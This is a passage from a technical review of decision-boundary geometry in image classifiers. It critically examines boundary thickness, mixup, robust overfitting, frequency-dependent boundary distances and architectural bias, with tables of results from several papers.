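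Yang and colleagues found that thickness shrinks when the attack is too small. They raised the attack size to 2.0 for adversarially trained networks, whose boundaries are farther away. The trends they report stayed the same when they repeated those measurements with sizes of 1.0 and 0.6, but thickness values from different attack sizes aren't directly comparable.

### Weight decay, mixup and corrupted images

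Yang and colleagues first compared three versions of normal training on several types of convolutional network, using CIFAR-10. The first had no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the second had the standard amount, and the third used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of a cat image and 30% of a dog image gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

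Mixup gave the thickest boundaries, and training without weight decay gave the thinnest. The boundaries became thinner at epochs 100 and 150, when the learning rate was divided by ten. In every type of network tested, accuracy on test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather, followed the same order as thickness. The thickness order also held on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and for a range of thresholds and attack sizes.

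Differences in confidence alone could explain the thickness results. Weight decay keeps weights small, which tends to keep scores small. Mixup penalizes a network for being certain about blended images. Networks usually fit their training data more closely after a learning-rate cut, which raises their confidence. Yang and colleagues didn't compare the networks at equal confidence, so their results don't show how much of the difference in thickness comes from the boundary's position.

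Yang and colleagues also related thickness to the information in adversarial perturbations. They perturbed training images until a network assigned them a random wrong class, then trained a second network on the perturbed images with those wrong labels. The second network can still do well on ordinary test images, because the perturbations contain patterns typical of the new class, but it did worse when the first network's boundary was thicker. They suggest that a thicker boundary may be more complex, which would make the perturbations more random, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

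### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, where a network resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images.

To see whether thickness tracks this gap, Yang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255. They varied one setting at a time, for about fifteen variants in total:

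- the initial learning rate
- the amount of weight decay
- the strength of an $\ell_1$ penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values
- the size of the square blanked out of each training image, a technique called cutout
- the epoch at which training stopped

The comparison included only settings with over 90% accuracy on unperturbed training images. A larger learning rate, stronger penalties, more cutout and earlier stopping all thickened the boundary. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust test accuracy and a smaller gap. The same pattern appeared in a second set of runs that used a learning-rate cut and stopped every network at the same point, so differences in training length don't explain it.

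Neither the smallest margin nor the average margin separated the more robust networks from the less robust ones. The smallest margin was close to zero for every network, because some training images always lie almost on the boundary. The average margin, measured along the attack direction, equals thickness with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so it differs only in its upper threshold from the thickness measure that did separate the networks. When Yang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1, thickness abruptly stopped separating the networks once $\beta$ was close to 1.

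The affine example suggests why the change is abrupt. If $F = 10$ at the input and $\|w\|_2 = 100$, the distance is 0.1 and $g$ at the input is 0.9999. Thickness is 0.029 for $\beta = 0.9$, 0.053 for $\beta = 0.99$ and 0.1 for $\beta = 1$. So for confident networks, most of the change from thickness to distance happens when $\beta$ is just below 1. If thickness separates the networks in the experiment but distance along the same segments doesn't, the useful part of thickness is how confident each network remains on the way from its training images to the boundary.

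### Why mixup should thicken the boundary

Yang and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, mixup maximizes a form of thickness. They consider two classes and every segment between training examples of opposite classes. They assume that the network fits the mixup targets perfectly, so its probabilities at each point on a segment equal the blended label. The probability difference $g$ then falls linearly from 1 to −1 along each segment.

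If we divide the range from −1 to 1 into $2c$ equal windows, each window has width $1/c$. The parts of a segment that fall in different windows don't overlap, so their shares add up to at most 1. For any function, then, at least one window has a share of $1/(2c)$ or less. A straight line gives every window exactly $1/(2c)$, which is the largest possible minimum. Mixup is therefore optimal in a minimax sense, because it maximizes the thickness of the thinnest window.

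With $c = 4$ there are eight windows, and a straight line gives each 12.5% of the segment. If the scores in the affine example are multiplied by 10 and the segment is centered on the boundary, running from $F = 20$ to $F = -20$, the window from 0 to 0.25 gets only 1.3% of the segment. This is because the network is nearly certain almost everywhere else.

The assumption of a perfect fit is the weakest part of the argument. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect fit requires, in some sense, a network of unlimited capacity, and that they don't know whether an approximate fit comes close to the maximum thickness. The theorem is also about segments between training examples, whereas the experiments measure thickness towards adversarial examples.

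Even where the theorem applies, maximum thickness doesn't guarantee robustness. Yang and colleagues point out that a function that swings back and forth between the classes can have the same thickness as the straight line. If $g$ falls from 1 to −1, rises back to 1 and falls to −1 again, in three equal stretches, it still lies in each window for 12.5% of the segment. But the first boundary crossing is a sixth of the way along instead of halfway, so the boundary is three times closer along the segment. This is why Yang and colleagues prefer to measure thickness towards adversarial examples, which are more likely to lie just past the nearest crossing.

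### Noisy mixup

Yang and colleagues then designed noisy mixup, a training method meant to thicken boundaries further. It adds a class called "NONE" for images of pure random noise and, with a probability of one half, replaces an image in the blend with a noise image. The network therefore learns to change its probabilities gradually between real images and noise, as well as between real images of different classes.

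The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks. The "separate noise" network also has the extra class, but its training never blends noise with real images. Yang and colleagues made the adversarial examples for the transferred attack using a different network. The direct attacks are 20-step projected gradient descent against the network itself.

| Dataset and training | Unperturbed | Corrupted | Transferred attack, 8/255 | Direct attack, 8/255 | Direct attack, 4/255 |
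|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0 | 78.5 | 46.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10, separate noise | 95.3 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 4.4 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 11.7 | 25.7 |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3 | 51.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2 | 52.5 | 60.1 | 1.5 | 6.7 |

Noisy mixup gave thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and did better under every kind of attack and corruption tested, but it lowered accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-100, using a larger network, ResNet-50, reduced that drop from 6.1 to 3.8 percentage points.

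The control shows that the gains have more than one source. On CIFAR-10, adding a separate noise class alone accounts for 3.6 of the 5.1 points gained on corrupted images, but a much smaller share of the gain under attack: 9.2 of 31.7 points for transferred examples and 2.4 of 9.7 for the stronger direct attack. Blending noise with real images therefore helps against attacks, but the resulting network is still far from robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step attack of the same size as the one that left noisy mixup with 11.7%.

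### A comparison of 1,344 networks

Yang and colleagues compared at most a few dozen networks in any one experiment, and all their adversarially trained networks used the same basic method. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues tested thickness and many other measures on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They trained three residual architectures with normal training, standard adversarial training, and two variants called TRADES and MART, which use different loss functions. They also varied the optimizer, batch size, number of attack steps, data augmentation, and use of extra data and early stopping.

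The networks' robust generalization gaps ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks resisted every attack on the training images, but none had a robust test accuracy above 65%. Kim and colleagues computed each measure on the training images, then calculated its Kendall rank correlation with the gap. If thick boundaries reduce overfitting, the correlation for thickness should be clearly negative.

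The table gives the correlation over all networks and the average correlation within groups of networks whose loss on attacked training images falls in the same bin of width 0.1. The probability margin is the correct class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class, so it isn't a distance in input space.

| Measure on training images | All networks | Similar loss under attack |
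|---|---|---|
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability margin, unperturbed images | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Probability margin, attacked images | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy loss, attacked images | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Norm of the loss gradient at the input | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Change in the output under attack (KL divergence) | −0.45 | −0.09 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.11 |
| Estimated sharpness (rise in loss when weights are perturbed) | −0.07 | −0.12 |

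Over the full pool, thickness is no better than guessing. Its correlation of −0.02 means that about 51% of pairs are in the expected order.

Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier results to the training methods. When they looked at each method separately, they found a strong correlation for standard adversarial training, the only kind of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues used. They show this correlation only in a plot, but the correlations for the four methods have a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so none can be stronger than about −0.44. At most 72% of pairs would then be ordered as expected.

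The normally trained networks explain part of the failure. Such a network usually has a thin boundary and misclassifies nearly every attacked image in both the training set and the test set, so its gap is close to zero. Among networks with a loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, thickness has a correlation of −0.50 with the gap. Within single training methods, the correlation averages −0.61 and hardly varies, so in this group thickness also predicts the gap for TRADES and MART. Across the full pool, thickness has a modest positive correlation of 0.32 with robust test accuracy itself.

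But in the same low-loss group, the loss on attacked training images correlates with the gap at −0.76. Adding thickness to a regression that already uses this loss barely improves the prediction of the gap, whereas adding the norm of the input gradient improves it noticeably. Consistent with this, the correlation for thickness disappears among networks with similar loss (last column of the table). Thickness therefore seems to track overfitting mainly because both depend on how closely a network fits its attacked training images. A very close fit makes the network confident on those images, which thins the boundary, and raises robust training accuracy, which widens the gap.

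The large correlations for the loss and the probability margin probably have the same cause. Kim and colleagues take them to mean that increasing the margin beyond some point harms robust generalization. The models with the highest robust test accuracies had losses between 0.5 and 1.0 on attacked training images, not the lowest losses.

They extended the comparison to over 100 published robust networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They name the loss, the probability margin and the norm of the input gradient as consistent measures in that comparison, but do not name thickness. Their own networks were all residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm perturbations, and they estimated robust accuracy with only 10 steps of projected gradient descent. Stronger attacks or other architectures might give different correlations.

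### Correlation and effect

These correlations don't show that thickness itself makes a network robust, and the affine example gives a reason to doubt it. Multiplying a trained network's scores by a positive constant changes its thickness but not the labels it predicts, so its accuracy, robust accuracy and robust generalization gap stay the same. A researcher could therefore reverse the thickness ranking of many pairs of networks without changing how robust they are.

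*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that many generalization measures are fragile, recommends checking that a measure stays the same under changes that leave a network's behaviour the same. If it doesn't, it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a real cause. Thickness fails this check because it changes when the network's scores are rescaled, while distance to the boundary does not. One remedy would be to rescale every network's scores to the same average confidence before measuring thickness, and then check whether thickness still predicts the gap.

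Training a network to be less confident differs from rescaling a finished one, because the scale of the scores affects the loss and its gradients. A penalty on thin boundaries during training could therefore also move the boundary. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing such a penalty with noisy mixup, but it changes the training data as well as the thickness. The five regularizers have a similar problem, because each can reduce overfitting in ways unrelated to thickness. A more informative experiment would train networks that differ in thickness but have the same distances to the boundary and the same training loss.

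Averaging over many settings can also make a measure look more reliable than it is. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures of ordinary generalization on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, checking each one separately against many changes in training. No measure, including some that had looked good on average, reliably predicted the direction of the effect on generalization in every case. Kim and colleagues found similar instability for robustness. When only one training setting varied at a time, the average correlations for thickness were between −0.17 and 0.07, with standard deviations from 0.45 to 1.00.

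### Later measures

Papers published since the large comparison have mostly cited thickness as earlier work and proposed something else. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, cite that comparison as evidence that existing measures are limited. They use effective dimensionality instead, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data have pinned down. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, it is

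$$N = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + z}$$

for a fixed constant $z > 0$. Each eigenvalue much larger than $z$ adds about 1 and each much smaller one adds almost nothing.

Networks with lower effective dimensionality were generally more robust, although ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets didn't fit the trend. For three architectures trained with and without adversarial methods, a linear fit to effective dimensionality accounted for at least 73% of the variation in robustness after the researchers removed outliers. They didn't measure thickness on the same networks, and they caution that their results don't establish a causal link.

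*RDI* (2025) addresses a practical drawback, which is that measuring thickness towards adversarial examples requires an attack. Its robustness difference index uses only unperturbed images and the network's feature vectors, taken from a layer near the output. Let $D_{\text{within}}$ be the average distance from these vectors to the centre of their predicted class, and $D_{\text{between}}$ the average distance from the class centres to the overall centre. The index is

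$$\text{RDI} = \frac{D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}}{\max(D_{\text{between}}, D_{\text{within}})}.$$

For distances of 10 between classes and 4 within them, the index is 0.6. Multiplying all the feature vectors by a constant leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the simplest form of the scale problem. The paper reports that the index correlates strongly with attack success rates and takes, on average, a thirtieth of the computing time of an evaluation by projected gradient descent. The paper compares the index with attack results and an older index called ROBY, but not with thickness, so it doesn't show which of the two predicts robustness better.

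In 2026, Burfitt and colleagues still described thickness as a demonstrated measure of adversarial robustness, but they measured the boundary's volume instead. Volume depends only on where the boundary lies, so rescaling the scores doesn't change it. However, they estimate it with an attack that relies on the gradient of the loss, which shrinks towards zero as a network becomes very confident. They report that many gradients far from the boundary were exactly zero in networks trained long past their best test loss. Overconfidence can therefore also distort the estimated volume, by making the attack miss boundaries that are close enough to count.

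## How features in the data set the distance in each direction

The decision boundary can be many times farther from an image in one direction than in another. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trace these differences to the training data. They claim that the boundary lies close to the data only along discriminative directions, in which the data carry information about the class. Moving an image in any other direction should barely change the network's predictions.

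### Distance by spatial frequency

To test this, they measure $\Delta_{\mathcal{S}}$, the length of the shortest perturbation within a subspace $\mathcal{S}$ that changes the label. This is the same quantity as for semi-random noise, but they choose the subspaces instead of drawing them at random. In the affine example, the unrestricted distance is 0.1. The distance rises to 0.4 in a subspace that contains a sixteenth of $\|w\|_2^2$, and to 10 in one that contains a ten-thousandth. If the subspace is perpendicular to $w$, no perturbation within it reaches the boundary.

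For images, the subspaces come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image of $N \times N$ pixels as a weighted sum of $N^2$ wave patterns. At pixel $(a, b)$, the pattern with frequencies $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos\frac{\pi(2a+1)i}{2N}\;\cos\frac{\pi(2b+1)j}{2N},$$

with all four indices running from 0 to $N-1$. The frequencies count how often the pattern changes sign along each axis. For a 32-pixel image, the pattern (0, 0) is uniform brightness, (1, 0) is a gradual change from one side to the other, and (31, 31) is a fine checkerboard. The patterns are perpendicular and can be scaled to length 1, so a perturbation has the same Euclidean length in frequencies as in pixels.

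Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues slide a block of 8 × 8 neighbouring frequencies (16 × 16 for ImageNet) from the lowest to the highest and measure the distance to the decision boundary within the subspace each block spans. They search with a version of DeepFool restricted to that subspace, and they don't enforce the valid pixel range.

In a doctoral thesis that also describes these experiments, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) defends DeepFool by arguing that attacks requiring more computation find very similar perturbations. AttackBench later found DeepFool much less accurate than other attacks in the full input space. Small differences between blocks are therefore unreliable, but a hundredfold difference is unlikely to come from the attack.

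### The argument

The full argument has five premises:

1. The boundary is much closer to the data in some directions than in others.
2. The directions in which it is close carry class information that the network uses.
3. If the training data carry no class information along a direction, training makes the network nearly insensitive to changes along it.
4. The data, rather than the architecture alone, determine which directions these are.
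5. Small changes to the training images can change which directions the network uses, and adversarial training makes networks robust in this way.

Nobody knows in advance which directions in photographs are discriminative, meaning that they carry class information. If researchers identify these directions by their short distance to the boundary, the claim that the boundary is close along discriminative directions is true by definition. Researchers can test the claim only on data where they control which directions carry class information.

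### One informative direction in a hundred

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues generated 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. Along one direction, $u_1$, a point's position depends only on its class. The other 99 contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, independent of the class. They rotated the data randomly so that $u_1$ isn't one of the coordinate axes. They then trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers, which reached 100% test accuracy. They also trained a logistic regression, whose boundary is flat. The table gives median distances, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

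| Subspace | Dimensions | Network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 1 | 2.5 (1.7–3.2) | 2.5 (2.4–2.6) |
| Everything perpendicular to $u_1$ | 99 | 12.4 (4.9–31.6) | 38.3 (36.7–39.9) |
| Random, perpendicular to $u_1$ | 3 | 102 (31–230) | 193 (185–201) |
| Random | 3 | 27.9 (17.2–80.6) | 12.1 (11.6–12.6) |

The paper puts the classes at +5 and −5, but a boundary midway between them would be 5 away from each. The measured distance of 2.5 suggests that the classes were at ±2.5.

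The boundary is clearly closest along $u_1$, as the claim predicts. But "nearly unchanged" overstates how stable the network is in the other directions. The noise in a typical point has length $\sqrt{99} \approx 10$, and a perturbation only slightly longer than that can change the label.

Some sensitivity to noise is unavoidable with a finite training set. For example, a linear classifier after one gradient step from zero has weights $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$, where $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The component of $w$ along $u_1$ grows in proportion to the number of points $N$, while each noise component is a sum of random terms and typically has size $\sqrt{N}$. With $N = 10{,}000$ and classes at ±2.5, the 99 noise components together are about 1/25 as long as the $u_1$ component, so the boundary is about 25 times farther away through the noise directions than along $u_1$.

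Logistic regression gives a ratio of 15 and the network only 5. The network's distances also vary much more from point to point. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that even a linear model would show finite, fluctuating distances, but the fluctuations in their linear model are small, so the network's boundary must bend into the noise directions more than a finite sample requires.

The last row shows that measurements in random subspaces mix the informative direction with the others and hide the contrast between them. A random three-dimensional subspace contains a little of $u_1$, and the earlier $\sqrt{d/m}$ law predicts a distance of about $2.5\sqrt{100/3} = 14$ for a flat boundary. (The paper prints this ratio inverted.)

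### Distances on real images

For normally trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary is close at low frequencies and far at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances are much more even across frequencies. The paper plots these distances but doesn't tabulate them. The trends are similar for other architectures on the same data and for blocks away from the diagonal. The distances are almost the same for training and test images.

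These measurements show that the distances differ but don't explain why. The networks might use class information at low frequencies, or convolutional networks might respond more strongly to low frequencies whatever the data contain.

### Removing frequencies from the training data

The boundary seemed close at every frequency on CIFAR-10, which made the dataset useful for testing the effect of removing some frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept only the lowest 16 × 16 frequencies of each training image, a quarter of the total, and trained DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, on the filtered images. Its boundary moved far away at high frequencies. Modas adds that the 5th percentile of the distance in the highest block was 5.05, so about 95% of test images were at least that far from the boundary in that block.

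The network trained on filtered images classified 89.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 93.0% after normal training. But the normally trained network classified only 27.5% of filtered test images correctly, because removing high frequencies perturbs images in directions where that network's boundary is close.

The high-frequency boundaries also moved farther away when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the original trained network and trained it for a few more epochs on filtered images. In a longer experiment, they trained a network on two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only the lowest 16 × 16 frequencies and one with only the highest. They then removed the high-frequency images from training for 30 epochs and put them back for another 30.

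| Stage | Accuracy, low-frequency images | Accuracy, high-frequency images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 86.6% | 57.3% |
| After 30 epochs on low frequencies only | 87.8% | 10.0% |
| After 30 more epochs on both | 86.1% | 59.1% |

In the middle stage, the high-frequency boundaries disappeared and accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to chance. Both recovered when those images returned. The high-frequency boundaries had not noticeably hurt accuracy on low-frequency images, so the network didn't need to lose them to classify the low-frequency images.

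### Reversing the order of frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the frequencies in each image by taking its discrete cosine transform, swapping the lowest frequencies with the highest along both axes, and transforming the result back into pixels. Unlike filtering, this keeps all the information in the images, and it preserves the distance between any two of them. If the architecture alone caused the boundary to be close at low frequencies, the boundary should still be close there after training on reversed images.

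On MNIST and ImageNet, reversing the data also reversed the pattern of distances, although not as an exact mirror image. On CIFAR-10, little change was visible because the distances were so even to begin with. The architecture and training method were essentially the same before and after, so the data must have a large influence on where the boundary is close.

Modas concludes that the experiments rule out architecture and training algorithm as alternative explanations. The experiments do rule out architecture as the only cause, but the accuracies show that it still matters. The table also includes adversarially trained networks. For these, the researchers reversed the perturbation limits along with the images, so the attacker's task was equivalent.

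| Data and network | Normal training: original | Normal training: reversed | Adversarial training, under attack: original | Adversarial training, under attack: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 89.4% | 87.4% | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 88.7% | 52.4% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 91.2% | 54.9% | 42.3% |
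| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 68.1% | – | – |

If a method treated all frequencies equally, the two figures in each pair should be about the same, but on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack falls by 13 to 15 percentage points. The ImageNet comparison is less reliable because training on the reversed images stopped at epoch 68 of 90. These results are consistent with evidence that convolutional networks favour some directions before training begins.

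### Class information or image energy

Reversal also doesn't separate class information from energy, meaning squared length. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Reversing an image's frequencies moves this energy together with the class information, and filtering removes both. The boundary might therefore be close wherever images have a lot of energy, whether or not that energy helps to tell classes apart.

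A theorem from Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, shows how this could happen. They call a dataset sparse if a certain kind of classifier can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others. For such data, they prove that the lowest training loss under a limit on the network's slopes and offsets requires

$$J_x = c\,x^\top$$

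at every training input $x$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the class scores and $c$ is a vector with one entry per class. The scores then change only along $x$ itself. To first order, the distance to the boundary within a block of frequencies is inversely proportional to the length of the image's own content in that block. The boundary would be close at low frequencies simply because the image has more energy there.

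In those experiments, the alignment between slopes and inputs grew with network capacity and shrank with data augmentation, so it depends on the network and how it is trained. The synthetic data are also evidence against alignment as a general explanation. The noise in each point has length 10 and the informative part about 2.5, so a fully aligned classifier would have its boundary four times closer through the noise directions than along $u_1$. The trained network's boundary was instead five times farther away through the noise directions. But these data, with 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, are much denser than photographs, so the result may not carry over. A direct test would be to add strong high-frequency noise, unrelated to the class, to every training image. If class information sets the distance, the boundary should stay far away at high frequencies.

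Walker and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that training removes unneeded sensitivity by itself. For a piecewise-affine network without offsets, the scores at $x$ are $J_x x$. If $u$ is perpendicular to $x$, adding a term $c\,u^\top$ to $J_x$ doesn't change these scores, because $u^\top x = 0$. The term makes the network sensitive to perturbations along $u$, but the loss at $x$ provides no gradient that would remove it.

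Other training inputs can provide that gradient if they vary along $u$, as the noise in the synthetic data does. Low-pass CIFAR-10 images have no high-frequency content, so they cannot provide it directly. Weight decay could remove the sensitivity instead. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 50 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. At the published learning rate and momentum, this alone would shrink an otherwise unused weight to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting value. The effect on convolutional networks is less clear because the same filters respond to both low and high frequencies. The extra training on filtered images lasted only a few epochs, which was probably too short for weight decay to explain the change.

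Walker and colleagues remove this sensitivity by penalizing the squared size of $J_x$ during training. They tested the penalty on networks whose test accuracy rises long after training accuracy levels off. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, it cut the average time until that rise from 2,070 epochs to 329. They don't cite the 2020 paper, and their results don't contradict its measured distances. But the results make it less certain that ordinary gradient descent produces insensitivity wherever information is missing.

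### Absent information and unused information

A distant boundary in some direction shows that a network doesn't use that direction, but the direction may still carry class information. Normally trained MNIST networks, for example, have distant boundaries at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest 14 × 14 frequencies, a quarter of the total, from every image and trained a ResNet-18 on the remaining higher frequencies. It reached 98.7% accuracy on filtered test images, compared with 15.7% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary MNIST.

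In their review of the field, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that several classifiers can generalize well from the same data while relying on different information. Networks therefore place their boundaries close to the data along some discriminative directions, but not necessarily all, and the data alone don't determine which ones.

A fairly close boundary doesn't prove that a direction is informative. In the synthetic data, the boundary was a finite distance away even in directions that contained only noise, and it was closer for the network than for logistic regression. Inferring what information a network uses requires a large difference in boundary distance between directions, preferably confirmed by removing the suspected information and retraining.

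The contrast in distance also depends on the choice of coordinates. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the cosine patterns with random perpendicular directions, the distances for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were of the same order in every block. Frequency bands are clearly better than random directions, but Modas acknowledges that they don't match the networks' features perfectly and that a better basis would probably show a sharper contrast. For example, a sharp edge in an image spreads over many frequencies. The even distances on CIFAR-10 could therefore have come from each block mixing directions the network uses with ones it doesn't. Filtering showed that the network used high frequencies, but not which patterns within them. An alternative is principal components, which Mouton and colleagues used for constrained margins. They adapt to the dataset, but directions with high variance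 need not be informative.

### Small changes to the training data

In a second synthetic dataset, the classes alternate along $u_2$ in 12 clusters spaced 10 apart. Along $u_1$, one class is at $\varepsilon$ and the other at $-\varepsilon$. A network can separate the classes with either a complicated boundary that passes between neighbouring clusters, 5 away from each, or a straight one at distance $\varepsilon$ from each class.

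For $\varepsilon$ below 0.2, the trained networks used the alternating pattern and were almost insensitive to $u_1$. Above 0.5, they switched abruptly to the straight boundary. Test accuracy was 100% throughout, and Modas reports that other random seeds gave the same result. Moving the points by about half a unit changed the shape of the boundary and brought it about ten times closer to the data. Training evidently doesn't maximize the distance to the boundary here. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that it tends to place points of the same class in one connected region, joined by straight paths where possible.

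They also replaced 100 random CIFAR-10 training images with their DeepFool adversarial examples, kept the original labels, and continued training a ResNet-18. The boundary moved far away from these 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy rose from 89% to 90%.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that a small number of training samples determines each part of the boundary. To support this further, they trained networks on points from concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 3 for one class and 4 and 5 for the other. The average radius of the boundary was 3.47 with all four spheres and 3.50 with only the spheres of radius 3 and 4, so the spheres of radius 1 and 5 had almost no effect. With only those two spheres, the average was 2.75. They acknowledge that the conjecture needs more evidence.

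### Adversarial training by frequency

Adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary most in high-frequency directions. For a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 3, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report high-frequency distances about a hundred times those of the normally trained network. They found the same effect on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

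This is surprising for two reasons. On ImageNet, the normally trained network's distances to the boundary in high-frequency directions were already much larger than the training perturbations, so no allowed perturbation confined to those frequencies would have changed the label. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations made during training had nearly all their energy at low frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compare this to the alternating clusters, where a small shift along $u_1$ greatly changes the distance along $u_2$. In their account, perturbing the training images makes some features less useful, and the network then becomes insensitive to them.

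The affine classifier suggests a simpler mechanism. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ lowers $F$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, so adversarial training penalizes $\|w\|_2$, which pulls every component of $w$ towards zero at the same relative rate. Components that help classification stay large because shrinking them raises the loss, but a component that hardly helps can shrink by orders of magnitude, even if it contributed little to the perturbations from the start. The distance would then grow most at the frequencies that help classification least, without any abrupt change in the boundary's shape. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

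On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 does not use some high-frequency features that the normally trained one uses. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 82.9%, about 10 points lower than after normal training. Training on low-pass images also made the network insensitive to high frequencies, but lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points. The loss of high-frequency features therefore probably explains only a minor part of the accuracy drop from adversarial training.

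## How architecture favours some directions

In the frequency-reversal experiments, researchers kept the architecture fixed and changed the data. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) isolated the architecture's effect by training several networks on datasets that differed only in which direction separated the classes. They found that large convolutional networks often failed on datasets that logistic regression classified perfectly.

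### One informative direction at a time

Each dataset consists of points

$$x = \varepsilon\, y\, v + w,$$

where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1), $v$ is a unit vector that carries the class, and $w$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction perpendicular to $v$. In the main experiment, the points were 32 × 32 greyscale images, so they had 1,024 dimensions. There were 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$. The classes are only 2 apart along $v$, while the noise in a typical image has length $3\sqrt{1023} = 96$. But there is no noise along $v$ itself, so a hyperplane perpendicular to $v$ separates the classes perfectly.

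The datasets are rotated copies of one another, so a method with no directional bias should do equally well on all of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took $v$ from the Fourier basis, whose wave patterns resemble the cosine transform's, and trained LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on each dataset. Test accuracy varied greatly with the frequency of $v$, and in a different way for each architecture. DenseNet-121 generalized for only a few directions. All the networks except LeNet fitted the training images almost perfectly, so their low test accuracy on some datasets was due to overfitting.

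Logistic regression succeeds here because its boundary can't bend. A flat boundary can usually separate at most about two randomly labelled points per dimension, or about 2,000 here, so logistic regression can't fit 10,000 images using the noise alone and has to use $v$. A deep network can bend its boundary around individual training images, so it can fit them without using $v$.

The failures depended on the amount of noise and data. Without noise, the networks generalized for nearly every direction, although LeNet still failed on a few. With enough training images, ResNet-18 generalized perfectly for every direction. ResNet-18 can therefore represent all of these boundaries, but the bias makes it need more data to learn some of them. Even with little noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), networks also took many more iterations to reach a small training loss for some directions than for others.

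The bias almost disappeared when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues drew the directions at random. Each random direction mixes all the frequencies, so the networks had the same accuracy on most of these datasets.

### Pooling

Pooling layers shrink an image by replacing each small block of values with one value, such as their average or maximum. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed these layers, test accuracy improved and became about equal across frequencies. Removing pooling increases a network's capacity, so excess capacity can't be the only cause of the overfitting.

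Pooling can destroy information in some directions. Suppose that $v$ is a pattern with $\ell$ full waves across a 32-pixel image, and that the first layer averages 2 × 2 blocks. Averaging multiplies the pattern's amplitude by $\cos(\pi\ell/32)$. The pooled image is only 16 pixels wide, which is too coarse to distinguish $\ell$ waves from $16 - \ell$ waves. The pattern with $16 - \ell$ waves contains only noise, and averaging multiplies its amplitude by $\sin(\pi\ell/32)$. The best possible accuracy for a classifier that works from the pooled image is therefore

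$$\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\cot\frac{\pi\ell}{32}\Big).$$

The table gives this limit for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$.

| Waves across the image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy after pooling | 100% | 95% | 79% | 63% | 55% | 50% |

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear pooling. Their printed formula contains an extra factor because the proof scales down the noise without scaling down the signal, but the factor doesn't change the order of the directions.

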